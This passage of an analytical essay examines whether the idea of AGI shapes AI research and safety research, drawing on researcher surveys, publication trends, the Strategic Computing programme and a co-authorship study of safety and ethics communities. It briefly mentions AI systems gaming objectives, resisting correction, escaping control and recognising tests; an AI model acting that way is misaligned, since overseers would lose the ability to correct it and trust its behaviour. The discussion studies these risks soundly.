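O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The result is good evidence that existential risk did not dominate researchers' thinking in 2024. It doesn't show that 97% of them dismissed the risk, because each person could name only one greatest worry. For example, only 4.0% named privacy, but when the same researchers could pick several harms from a list, using people's data without consent was among the three they picked most often.

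The figure also depends on how answers were categorized. An answer about AI systems gradually disempowering humans went under "disempowerment", and one saying that AGI was coming before people were ready went under "safety".

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
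| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Together these categories account for 12% of researchers, or less if some answers fell into more than one, so nearly nine in ten named something else. This generous count puts worries connected with advanced AI slightly above malicious use, although not everyone in these categories was thinking of catastrophe.

The team concludes that researchers see AI as a "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The researchers' worries fit that description, since most are about what people do with AI, but half of the researchers thought AGI was inevitable, which fits it less well.

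### Asking for the probability of extinction

Grace and colleagues asked for something quite different. Their survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked people to assume that it would exist one day. The median respondent then gave a 5% chance that its long-run effect would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Other questions asked about extinction more directly, and no respondent saw more than one of these:

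| Cause of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Wording also affected the answers. The group asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave higher figures than the group asked about extinction from AI advances in general, although the first can't be more likely because it is only one form of the second. The same pattern appeared in the 2022 survey. Describing a particular route to disaster probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

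Forecasts of dates varied even more. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, though respondents may have imagined more physical work when they thought about occupations.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the experimenters asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. A researcher who had never thought about extinction might likewise write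 5% because it seems a suitably small number.

The wording of the open-ended question also affects the answers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the UCL team valued the answers as a record of how researchers saw risk, not as predictions. Asking people what worries them now will favour harms they have seen, such as fake videos, over a disaster they think has a 5% chance of happening in thirty years. A question about probabilities brings that disaster to mind but doesn't measure how much people care about it.

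### Where the surveys agree

The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher could give extinction a 5% chance, name misinformation as the greatest worry, and want more safety research. Many researchers probably held roughly these views. When Grace and colleagues listed eleven troubling scenarios, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario. Disinformation was also among the three harms UCL's respondents picked most often.

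Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. They defined it as any research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, with examples that included making models easier to understand, developing policies to benefit the public, and addressing long-term existential risks. Some respondents saw a version that added work on bias, but their answers did not differ significantly. The result shows broad support for reducing risk, but not how much of that support was for preventing extinction.

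A narrower question on alignment drew more mixed answers. The survey summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

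### Newer evidence

These opinions are now two or three years old, and the forecasts have proved inaccurate. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. About three years later, an AI system produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts were still divided in 2025, when a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%.

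AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers. The title of its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, indicates that expected dates had moved closer again. The best recent evidence on AGI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports answers from April and May 2026 by a panel that includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI researchers.

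The institute defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happened. Agreement could come years after the system itself. Because the definition is so strict, the forecast is also compatible with Brockman's belief that OpenAI has already reached AGI by a looser one.

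Many of the same people had answered a question about AI's importance nine months earlier. Since then, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, had risen from 38% to 53%. Most experts still compared AI to another technology, and on average they gave an 11% chance to the highest level, comparable to the rise of humans.

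Progress was faster than even this panel expected. It predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert about 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a new Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed three weeks later.

Researchers may also have become more cautious about speed, but the two surveys compared here asked questions too different to measure a change. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them more optimistic for humanity, while 38% preferred faster progress. The two questions could draw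 different answers from the same researcher, who might want to slow the few most powerful models and speed up everything else.

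## Does the AGI frame change which research questions are asked?

Finding out whether the idea of AGI affects what researchers study requires looking at the research itself. Opinion surveys can't show this, because many researchers expect AGI without making it their main aim. A hypothetical example shows what differences to look for.

### Sorting patients: an invented example

Suppose an emergency department wants a language model to help nurses decide which patients should see a doctor first. The model reads a nurse's notes and the patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure, then suggests how urgent the case is. People who hold the five positions described earlier would probably study this model in different ways.

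| Position | Question | Experiment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is a useful goal and warning | Can a general model match skilled staff, and will it cheat? | Compare it with nurses on familiar and unfamiliar illnesses; reward it for short waits in a simulation | It matches the median nurse and doesn't downgrade sick patients to shorten the queue |
| AGI is a bad goal | What exactly should improve, and for whom? | Agree on one outcome with patients and nurses, then test for it | More heart-attack patients see a doctor within ten minutes |
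| Talk of AGI serves companies | Who says it works, and who gains? | Have outsiders compare it with a simple scoring rule and with hiring another nurse | The benefit survives outside testing and justifies the price |
| AI is a normal technology | Does it work on a busy night? | Run it without showing staff the results, then introduce it on some shifts | Staff miss fewer emergencies and don't face too many false alarms |
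| AI is a social technology or an aid | What can nurses and the model do together, and whom does the model overlook? | Compare nurses alone, the model alone and both; check unusual cases separately | The pair does best, including on unusual cases |

The same result can count as success in one row and failure in another. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients need a doctor immediately. The model rates urgency correctly for 920 patients and the nurses for 880, but the model misses 10 of the 50 emergencies and the nurses miss 5. A researcher measuring overall skill would report progress, while one measuring missed emergencies would stop the trial.

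A careful hospital would want most of these experiments, so the frame matters most when there is money for only one or two. Avoiding talk of AGI wouldn't guarantee good questions, because people also make unproven claims about narrow uses of AI, and Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, includes patient triage among them. Thais also argues that hype, including talk of AGI, favours some research directions over others, but doesn't measure the effect.

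### How a frame could reach the laboratory

A frame is most likely to affect research through the things researchers compete for, such as jobs, computers and recognition.

| Route | How the AGI frame could work | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Broad tests of ability become the standard for good work | Papers report general scores and seldom test real use |
| Hiring | Laboratories recruit people whose subjects seem to lead to AGI | Job advertisements change after a laboratory adopts the goal |
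| Computing power | Managers reserve chips for the largest general models | Other projects lose chips, even when they are useful or profitable |
| Publication | Reviewers favour apparent steps towards AGI, or companies keep them secret | Acceptance rates differ for similar papers; technical details disappear |
| Prestige | Citations and press attention go to work that mentions AGI | Similar results attract more citations when the authors use the term |

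Most of this evidence could be explained without the AGI frame. For example, a company with a profitable chatbot has good reasons to reserve chips for it and keep its methods secret even if nobody there believes in AGI. To show that the frame affects research, researchers would need to find that work changed more where the frame was stronger and other conditions were similar.

### What influential papers valued before ChatGPT

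*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) provides a baseline from older papers. The researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They noted, sentence by sentence, every quality that each paper's authors treated as desirable. The most common were performance (in 96% of papers), generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%).

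Social purposes were much rarer. Of the papers, 68% mentioned no social need that the work might meet, only 4% rigorously explained how the work connected to one, and 98% mentioned no possible negative effects. The share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% a decade later.

Identifying values takes judgement, and Birhane and colleagues' annotators reached only moderate agreement on which values each paper contained. They agreed much more closely on which values were most common overall, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. The sample also represents influential papers rather than ordinary ones.

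"Generalisation" in these papers means working well on data a model wasn't trained on, which is much narrower than general intelligence. None of the six leading values requires a belief in AGI, and the papers from 2008 and 2009 predate both DeepMind and OpenAI. Asking which patients a system would help was therefore already unusual in influential machine learning papers before ChatGPT. Someone who blames the AGI frame for this neglect would have to show that the frame made the neglect worse.

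### The move to language models

Research has since shifted heavily towards language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". In 2025, 3,720 did, about 19% of that year's papers.

In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. The number of papers related to large language models rose from 503 in 2019 to 7,109 in 2024, when they made up more than 60% of papers at the main natural language processing conferences and about 20% at machine learning conferences.

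The apparent size of the shift depends on how papers are counted. Khanbayov and Kurban gave the exact label "large language models" to only about 10% of the 2025 papers at ACL, one of those language conferences. They counted a paper's leading keywords, whereas Xia and colleagues counted any paper that their classifier marked as related to language models, including papers that apply one to another subject.

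The five conferences grew so quickly that even the number of papers without a language-model keyword nearly doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025. But some older subjects now make up a smaller share of papers. The number of ACL papers on machine translation has stayed flat since 2022, while the conference has more than doubled in size. This may be partly because there is less reason to build a separate translation program when a general model translates well.

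*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the variety of topics in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. It compared how often pairs of papers used each word or technical term, and scored the distance between them from 0 (identical use) to 1 (nothing in common). The average distance stayed nearly flat in mathematics and physics but fell almost in a straight line in computer science. The paper attributes the fall to researchers converging on subjects such as deep learning and generative AI.

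The narrowing began well before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. If the public excitement about AGI that followed the release had been the main cause, the narrowing should have sped up. The pursuit of AGI could still have had an earlier influence, because DeepMind and OpenAI were already pursuing it for much of the period.

### Testing systems where people use them

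Researchers can also ask too few kinds of question about the same model. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from universities and companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, argues that fixed benchmarks are a poor guide to how systems perform in real use. It cites a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context.

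Weidinger and colleagues want AI researchers to learn from fields such as medicine, where testing happens in stages and continues after approval. For example, reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Similarly, if a hospital used an AI model, nurses would report cases in which its advice delayed treatment, and researchers would use the reports to write better tests. Weidinger and colleagues also argue that if users often misunderstand code that runs correctly, benchmarks should test whether people can read the code as well as whether it runs.

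Weidinger and colleagues ask researchers to move from broad claims of "general intelligence" to measures for particular tasks. This partly supports the view that the AGI frame influences benchmarks. But they mainly blame the open-ended design of the systems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this problem generality debt, and it can arise without any talk of AGI.

Cost also affects which tests researchers choose. Running Stanford's HELM tests once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on advanced chips for the others. Older benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours. A hospital trial would also need patients, staff time and ethical approval, so researchers with small budgets might choose a fixed benchmark whatever their views on AGI. Some newer tests measure practical work. Companies building towards AGI now use one of them, the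 Remote Labor Index, to promote their models.

### Chollet's complaint

François Chollet, who wants researchers to reach AGI, has complained that AI research has narrowed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he estimated that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He said OpenAI had led other laboratories to stop publishing their most advanced research, and that the excitement it created around language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". In his view, the field advanced faster in 2015 and 2016, even though far fewer people worked on AI, because they explored more directions.

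The AGI frame doesn't have to favour language models. Chollet considered them a detour from AGI and wanted more variety in research approaches because AGI was the goal. He designed the ARC puzzles partly to make researchers wonder why machines struggled with problems most people found easy. That question comes directly from comparing machines with human intelligence, so in this case the AGI frame encouraged a new line of research.

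The estimate of five to ten years is a guess. Checking it would require knowing how quickly AI would have advanced if OpenAI had behaved differently. Six months later, in a comment Willison reproduced, Chollet called OpenAI's o3 model a "surprising and important" advance because it could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not.

Later results further weakened the idea that language models were a detour. In the podcast, Chollet proposed using deep learning to guide a search for small programs that solve each new puzzle. In Zeng and colleagues' successful method for ARC-AGI-3, described earlier, language models wrote a game's rules as a program and tested it. Work on language models therefore supplied a large part of what Chollet wanted. It could still have delayed other useful ideas, particularly if companies kept their findings secret.

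### Would research have narrowed anyway?

Scientific competition can narrow a field even without talk of AGI. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises Koch and Peterson's argument about why several older methods faded after deep learning took off around 2014. If researchers need the highest accuracy score to publish in a prestigious venue, improving a proven method is safer than inventing one. Deep learning was a safe choice because developers could reliably raise its scores by scaling it up. Chollet similarly says that benchmarks tend to attract attention only after someone has made progress on them, and that other teams then try to beat that result.

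Cheaper computing made larger experiments possible, and companies could afford more of them than universities. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) reports that companies' share of deep learning papers at major conferences rose more sharply after 2012. According to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), subjects with more computing terms in their abstracts had fewer papers written solely by academics. In language modelling, a 10% increase in those terms was associated with a 2.76% fall in the academic-only share. These figures fit the computing-power route, but companies' commercial plans could produce the same pattern.

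Universities nevertheless joined the move to language models. Xia and colleagues found that companies such as Google and Microsoft led the early publication rankings, but that by 2024 several universities, including Tsinghua and Nanyang Technological University, had overtaken many companies. They suggest that access to open models helped. Most of the leading subjects at these conferences were practical ones that researchers can work on without an opinion about AGI, such as making models cheaper to run, reducing false statements and repairing computer code.

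Research on diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and gradually removing it, grew almost as abruptly as research on language models, although an image generator is a much less obvious step towards AGI. Khanbayov and Kurban found about 128 papers on diffusion models in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has closer ties to AGI through Legg and Hutter's definition and DeepMind's early work, but it was already a large subject and grew steadily. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that researchers rush towards methods that have started to work, whether or not people associate them with AGI.

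The influence of belief in AGI is hard to separate from that of scaling's success, because the belief may have helped produce the success. OpenAI adopted its mission years before it had a popular chatbot to sell, and that mission may have made its leaders more willing to fund large, uncertain experiments. Once the experiments worked, customers and benchmark scores could attract other laboratories to scaling. A study that compared only laboratories with equally successful models would miss this early influence.

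### The Strategic Computing precedent

The US Strategic Computing Initiative, which predates the term AGI, shows how the research questions in a large AI programme can narrow. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran it from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of machine intelligence. At the start, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to develop chips, computers and AI software together and let useful applications emerge, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for specific products.

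Cooper prevailed, and the plan promised a driverless land vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that these applications helped win support for the programme and then set many of its research targets. For example, the pilot's assistant would need a computer that could understand 500 spoken words in a noisy place, so that became a target.

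The vehicle shows the drawbacks of this approach. Its builder, Martin Marietta, had to give frequent public demonstrations of driving on a road, so it used software that assumed the road was flat. Its subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads and couldn't be tested in a car park. The vehicle was also supposed to let university researchers test new ideas, but the company was too busy preparing for demonstrations to give them much time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worried that the demonstrations would displace the science, and proposed building their own vehicles.

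This history complicates the argument for replacing AGI with specific goals. The demonstration targets were specific and measurable, yet they discouraged research that might have been more widely useful. But they differed from the goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, because they were meant mainly to impress Congress and the military and left too little room for other approaches.

The larger goal had less influence on where the programme ended up. When expert systems proved disappointing, a new office director, Jack Schwartz, favoured more promising work on parallel computers, which divide a job among many processors. By 1993 the programme's aim was high-performance computing rather than machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman write that the programme "went where the technology allowed it to go". If the same is true now, researchers might have concentrated on language models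 under almost any description of the goal, because those models kept improving.

But Strategic Computing can't show what happens without an AGI-like frame, because it used a very similar one, promising machines that could see, hear, speak and think. That promise helped raise money for some subjects and not others. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding, and wonders what the programme could have achieved by supporting networks instead of AI.

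### Questions that general models raised

The focus on general models has also led researchers to ask new questions. In mathematics, people had long debated whether to trust proofs found by specialised programs. Mills reports a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased Claude model, which raises the different question of how a model that learned largely from human writing can find an argument nobody had written. The proof also gives mathematicians a reason to study which open problems suit such a model and how people can learn from its proofs.

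Biologists can now ask whether a system that wasn't designed for biology can suggest experiments worth doing. The confirmed hypotheses that Chen and colleagues cite suggest that it sometimes can. A narrow system such as AlphaFold can transform the study of proteins, but it can't read across fields and propose an experiment unrelated to proteins. Biologists would also need a way to choose among far more suggestions than they could test.

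Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, may have gained the most from the AGI frame. The dispute over maps inside Llama 2 began because a program trained on text seemed to have learned geography. Researchers also want to know whether a model's written reasoning reflects why it acted, and whether it recognises that someone is testing it. They would have much less reason to ask these questions about a program that only labels X-rays.

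Language models have also spread into other fields. Xia and colleagues found that by 2024 the models featured in more than 10% of papers at leading human-computer interaction conferences and were becoming more common in robotics. Research can therefore become less varied at language conferences while robotics researchers gain new methods and questions, a difference that an average across computer science hides.

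These gains are evidence for building general models, but only indirect evidence for the AGI frame, because a company that wanted one product for many customers could have built similar models. The frame deserves some credit if people started earlier or attempted something more ambitious because of it.

### How to measure the frame's effect

An experiment could separate the effect of the AGI frame from the effects of money and technology. A funder could invite 400 research teams to propose projects using the same language models, budget and computing power. Half the teams, chosen at random, would receive a call for research towards AGI, and the other half would receive a call for research on useful general-purpose AI. Readers who didn't know which call a team had received would record the proposal's main question, experiment and definition of success. If 30% of the first group and 45% of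 the second proposed tests with real users, the wording would be the likely cause of the difference.

That experiment would measure only the effect of a funding call. To study the longer-term effects of a company's mission, researchers could follow laboratories that adopted AGI as a goal and similar ones that didn't, starting several years before the change. They would compare papers, job advertisements and, if the laboratories agreed, records of who received computing power. Suppose language-model projects grew from 20% to 50% of the work at the first group and from 20% to 40% at the second. The extra ten percentage points would be an estimate of the frame's effect, if that share had been changing at a similar rate in both groups beforehand and the groups had similar revenues and access to chips.

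Software could help classify the papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) describes plans to examine whether the values in papers are related to their funding. Birhane and colleagues found that the automatic methods they tried missed subtle values, so people would still need to check a sample. Finding fair comparisons would be hardest, because a laboratory may announce an AGI mission only after deciding to build larger models.

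## Does the AGI frame change what safety researchers work on?

Safety researchers have to imagine a failure before they can prevent it, so a frame could influence them more than it does other researchers. Someone who imagines a future AGI pursuing the wrong goal will look for different weaknesses from someone who imagines a bank's software refusing loans to poor neighbourhoods. The first concern roughly matches the AI safety community, and the second AI ethics. The two communities work somewhat separately, but the best available study can't show whether the AGI frame is the reason. Recent research agendas suggest that incidents have changed safety priorities more than vocabulary has.

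### One failure, two diagnoses

Suppose a company trains a program to rank job applicants, using records of which past employees won promotion, and the program ranks women below equally qualified men. One diagnosis is that the company chose the wrong objective, because it wanted good employees but rewarded the program for predicting promotions. Another is that the program accurately reproduced the bias of the managers who chose whom to promote. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) associate the first kind of diagnosis with safety research. They say ethics research more often blames social systems whose inequalities AI repeats on a larger scale.

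| | The objective was wrong | The program reproduced a social arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | The gap between what the company wanted and what it rewarded | Who won promotion, and who decided |
| Methods | Search for shortcuts; study the program's internal workings | Compare results for different groups; talk to applicants and staff |
| Remedies | A better objective, human feedback, monitoring, an off-switch | Fairer promotions, a right of appeal, or no program at all |
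| What could still go wrong | A well-designed program serves an unfair employer | A fair employer's program finds a shortcut to its new objective |

Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, found a similar contrast between AI safety and fair machine learning, the technical side of ethics research. Safety researchers hope to design a system that won't fail, and if it does, their main recourse is to switch it off. Fairness researchers expect some failures, so they want people to be able to contest a system's decisions. If a system can't be corrected without doing harm along the way, they may refuse to use it.

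Dean and colleagues applied both approaches to consumer drones. Safety researchers would worry about the long-term behaviour of swarms and about drones that autonomously attack people. Fairness researchers would ask whether a drone's camera misidentifies some groups more than others, and might reject its use for surveillance. Engineers in a third field, which studies machines that operate around people, would calculate whether the drone could hit somebody and would seek official certification. Their work protects people without referring to AGI or injustice, so the two approaches don't cover everything that could reasonably count as safety.

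Diagnosing a wrong objective doesn't depend on AGI either, as the boat-racing program showed. The AGI frame adds the expectation that the same mistake will become catastrophic in a more capable system. An employer can stop using a bad ranking program, but a more capable system might resist correction. Someone expecting AGI therefore has much more reason to study corrigibility and how people could supervise a system more capable than they are. If the frame changes safety research, its effect should be clearest in those two subjects.

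### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the communities are by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They identified the relevant papers using 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias".

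In a trial, the keyword search found most of the relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and reject papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two human readers checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed closely with them.

The keywords alone then determined each paper's label. There were 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords, 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords, and 609 mixed papers that matched both. Roytburg and Miller labelled each author the same way, using the combined keywords from all of that author's papers.

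Roytburg and Miller measure homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, as the share of collaborations that join two people with the same label. They report homophily of 83.1% among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. It was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

High homophily can arise by chance. If 90% of the guests at a wedding belong to the bride's family and the rest to the groom's, about 82% of randomly chosen pairs will come from the same family, even if the guests mix freely. Roytburg and Miller therefore compared the real network with two kinds of random network. The first kept all the collaborations but shuffled the labels among the authors. The second kept each author's number of collaborators but changed who they were. Fewer than one in a hundred of the random networks had as much homophily as the real one.

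These tests don't fix a problem with how the study labels authors. If a specialist in reward hacking and a specialist in bias write a paper together, its keywords count towards both their labels, so at least one of them becomes mixed. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can therefore never be coauthors. Shuffling the labels removes that restriction, which makes the real network look more divided by comparison. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% were mixed, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they handled those authors when calculating the 83.1%.

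Their results for papers are more convincing. In that network, two papers are linked if they share an author, and one person can write both a pure safety paper and a pure ethics paper. Homophily was 71.2%. By a rough calculation from the number of each kind of paper, only about 41% of links would join two safety papers or two ethics papers if authors chose subjects at random. Researchers therefore tend to stay on one side. But most researchers specialise, so it would be useful to compare two neighbouring fields with no quarrel, such as translation and speech recognition. If those were equally separate, a dispute about AGI would explain little of the separation between safety and ethics.

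The study's other main result is that a few people connect the two communities. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, but the detailed results measure this for authors rather than papers. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from a few very well-connected authors who would link almost any two groups in the network.

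Chains of co-authors also don't divide safety and ethics researchers neatly into two closed camps. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs of authors, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, against 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, so ethics researchers were, if anything, further from each other than from safety researchers.

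Co-authorship data can't show why researchers don't work together. Differences in training, employers, funders or conferences could produce the same network, and researchers can learn from papers by people they never work with. The study also left out preprints and company reports.

The labels "safety" and "ethics" also don't show whether a researcher uses the AGI frame. Someone who studies how medical software handles unfamiliar scans could count as a safety researcher, and someone who builds a hate-speech filter could count as an ethics researcher. Testing the frame's influence would require finding out which safety researchers justify the work in their papers by referring to future AGI, then checking whether they collaborate with ethics researchers less than other safety researchers do.

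### How the safety community grew

The safety community's history shows more directly how ideas about AGI could have guided its work. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several groups together. It describes four ways the community developed and spread these ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. All four can affect what people study. For instance, a forecast can make a danger seem urgent, and a prize can encourage newcomers to work on a problem the judges have chosen.

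In its summary of a talk on the same research, Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP) writes that this culture joins its members' moral convictions to their claims about what is true. That is a reason to examine the claims carefully, but many research fields, including AI ethics, began with people who cared about a problem.

Safety and fairness research also had different institutions. Dean and colleagues reported in 2021 that AI industry leaders and philanthropic organisations concerned with existential risk had taken an interest in AI safety. Safety researchers had no conference of their own, though larger conferences held workshops on the subject and laboratories such as OpenAI hosted talks. Fairness researchers had had their own conference since 2017. Safety researchers relied heavily on forecasts by eminent technical experts, while fairness researchers preferred debates that included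 lawyers, social scientists and people affected by the technology. These differences could have kept the two communities apart even if their members had agreed about AGI.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that people worried about existential risk lost some of academia's strengths, as well as its drawbacks, by building an intellectual community outside it. But that community is no longer as separate as it was. In April 2025, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta joined officials from several governments and university researchers in Singapore to draw up an international safety agenda. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now brings safety and ethics researchers together at a conference, although Roytburg and Miller note that its call for papers still tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks.

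Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* says that the culture Ahmed and colleagues describe drives much of today's research and policymaking. Members of that culture have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, but other institutions can also use its work for their own purposes. For example, a government tester might borrow its methods for measuring hacking ability because officials are worried about attacks on power stations, without accepting its views on the far future.

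### Should "AI safety" include every harm?

The definition of "AI safety" matters more as more people join the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. This definition, which they call the Safety Conception, includes work on bias, misinformation, privacy and concentrated power as well as on terrorism and autonomous systems that escape control.

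Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked. In practice, though, people in the field often treat bias or privacy as marginal. They tend to reserve "safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems, or to treat it as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what the word should mean rather than how people most often use it. Philosophers call this method conceptual engineering.

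They care about the label because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, who gets funding and whom governments consult. If an official planning a hospital chatbot invites "AI safety experts" and interprets the phrase narrowly, the discussion may leave out the privacy of patients' records. Under the Safety Conception, researchers on social harms would take part in such discussions, and projects would compete on their merits. The broader meaning also makes it easier to see what different projects share. For example, a method for finding out what a model represents internally might reveal deception or discrimination.

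The drawback of defining safety this broadly is that the field would become very large. It would include an engineer trying to stop models from deceiving people, a lawyer suing over stolen training data and an economist studying layoffs. They all want to reduce harm, but they could hardly review each other's work. Calling all of it safety also doesn't settle how to divide the money, and a company could advertise a large safety budget while spending almost nothing on controlling its most capable models.

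"Harm" may not cover everything ethics researchers care about. Workers might object to a scheduling program because nobody consulted them, even if it gave them better hours. Roytburg and Miller describe ethics researchers as asking whose values and interests a system's objective represents, a question that remains even when nobody gets hurt. They also report the other side's complaint that calls for justice or inclusion can be hard for engineers to turn into changes to a model.

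Researchers could work together more without agreeing on the name. Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that require a model to resist jailbreaks (attempts to bypass its safeguards) and to meet standards of fairness between groups. These benchmarks could show whether a safeguard works only because it refuses too many harmless requests from one group. Neither community would have to accept the other's view of which harm matters most.

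### General-purpose AI as a replacement for AGI

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), the agenda from the Singapore meeting, instead draws the boundary by type of system. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed to the agenda, which focuses on "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. The term includes chatbots, models that handle images or sound, and agents. Even a mediocre system qualifies if it has enough uses, so nobody has to decide whether it matches human ability.

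The scope covers technical research but not policy research. It also excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, and so leaves out many of the systems that ethics researchers study, such as credit-scoring programs. Replacing "AGI" with "general-purpose AI" therefore removes the comparison with human ability but keeps generality as the test of what to study. The definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, and Roytburg and Miller complain that such reports have largely neglected bias and fairness. Changing the term hasn't been enough to get safety and ethics researchers to study the same subjects.

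The 2025 agenda also retains the concept of AGI. The term appears in the glossary, as an example of a system that might escape control, and in the title of a section on controlling AGI and superintelligence. A diagram presents AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The *Singapore Consensus* then uses this breakdown to suggest a way of avoiding AGI, which is to build safer systems that leave out one of the three. AlphaFold, for instance, is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, while a robotic lawnmower has only autonomy.

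A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, revised the agenda.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Technical research on general-purpose AI | The same |
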